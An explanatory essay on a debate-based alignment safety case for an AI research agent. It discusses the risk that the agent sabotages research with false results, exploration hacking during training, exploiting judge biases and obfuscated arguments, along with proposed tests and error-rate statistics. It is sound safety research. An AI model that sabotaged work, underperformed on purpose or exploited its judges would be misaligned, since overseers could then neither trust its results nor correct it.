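In a safety case, developers argue, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent could sabotage the research, for instance by producing false results. To prevent this, developers would train the agent through debate and continue the training during deployment.

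The argument rests on four claims:

- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
- An agent that plays this well gives correct answers most of the time.
- Its error rate stays low during use.
- The few remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

Trial debates mainly bear on the second claim. They would have to show that human judges make few systematic errors, because a debater can learn to exploit a consistent bias, whereas random errors should average out over training. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two, so the evaluator has to look for conditions that push verdicts in one direction, as altered presentation did in Liu and colleagues' study. Buhl and colleagues also assume that a model will stand in for the human judges, so the evaluator has to test the model's errors too. Agreement on rankings, such as Sternlicht and colleagues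 found, would be only part of that evidence.

The second claim also requires that debaters can't win with obfuscated arguments, which an evaluator could test by planting known flaws in long arguments. In addition, small errors in the subclaims must rarely change the conclusion, which an evaluator could test by slightly changing the subclaims' probabilities. Buhl and colleagues say they aren't yet sure how to support this last requirement and leave its evidence blank.

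Good verdicts alone wouldn't support the first claim, because an agent might avoid certain winning strategies during training so that training doesn't reinforce them. This is called exploration hacking. One test Buhl and colleagues suggest is to keep one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the fixed debater's score hardly falls, it probably wasn't avoiding winning strategies.

The fourth claim depends on how many errors the setting can tolerate. Suppose sabotage takes ten bad actions, and the agent takes 2,000 actions before developers reset it. At an error rate of 0.1%, the agent would take two bad actions on average, fewer than the ten it needs even if every error served the sabotage. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, an evaluator would need about 3,000 independent tests without an error. Most debate trials have had a few hundred verdicts and far more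 errors. Even 3,000 error-free tests in mathematics might not show that the error rate would be as low on research questions whose answers nobody can check.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after its development. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. A developer who followed that practice would run trial debates early enough for the results to change the training, then repeat them whenever the agent, the judge or the kind of question changed.
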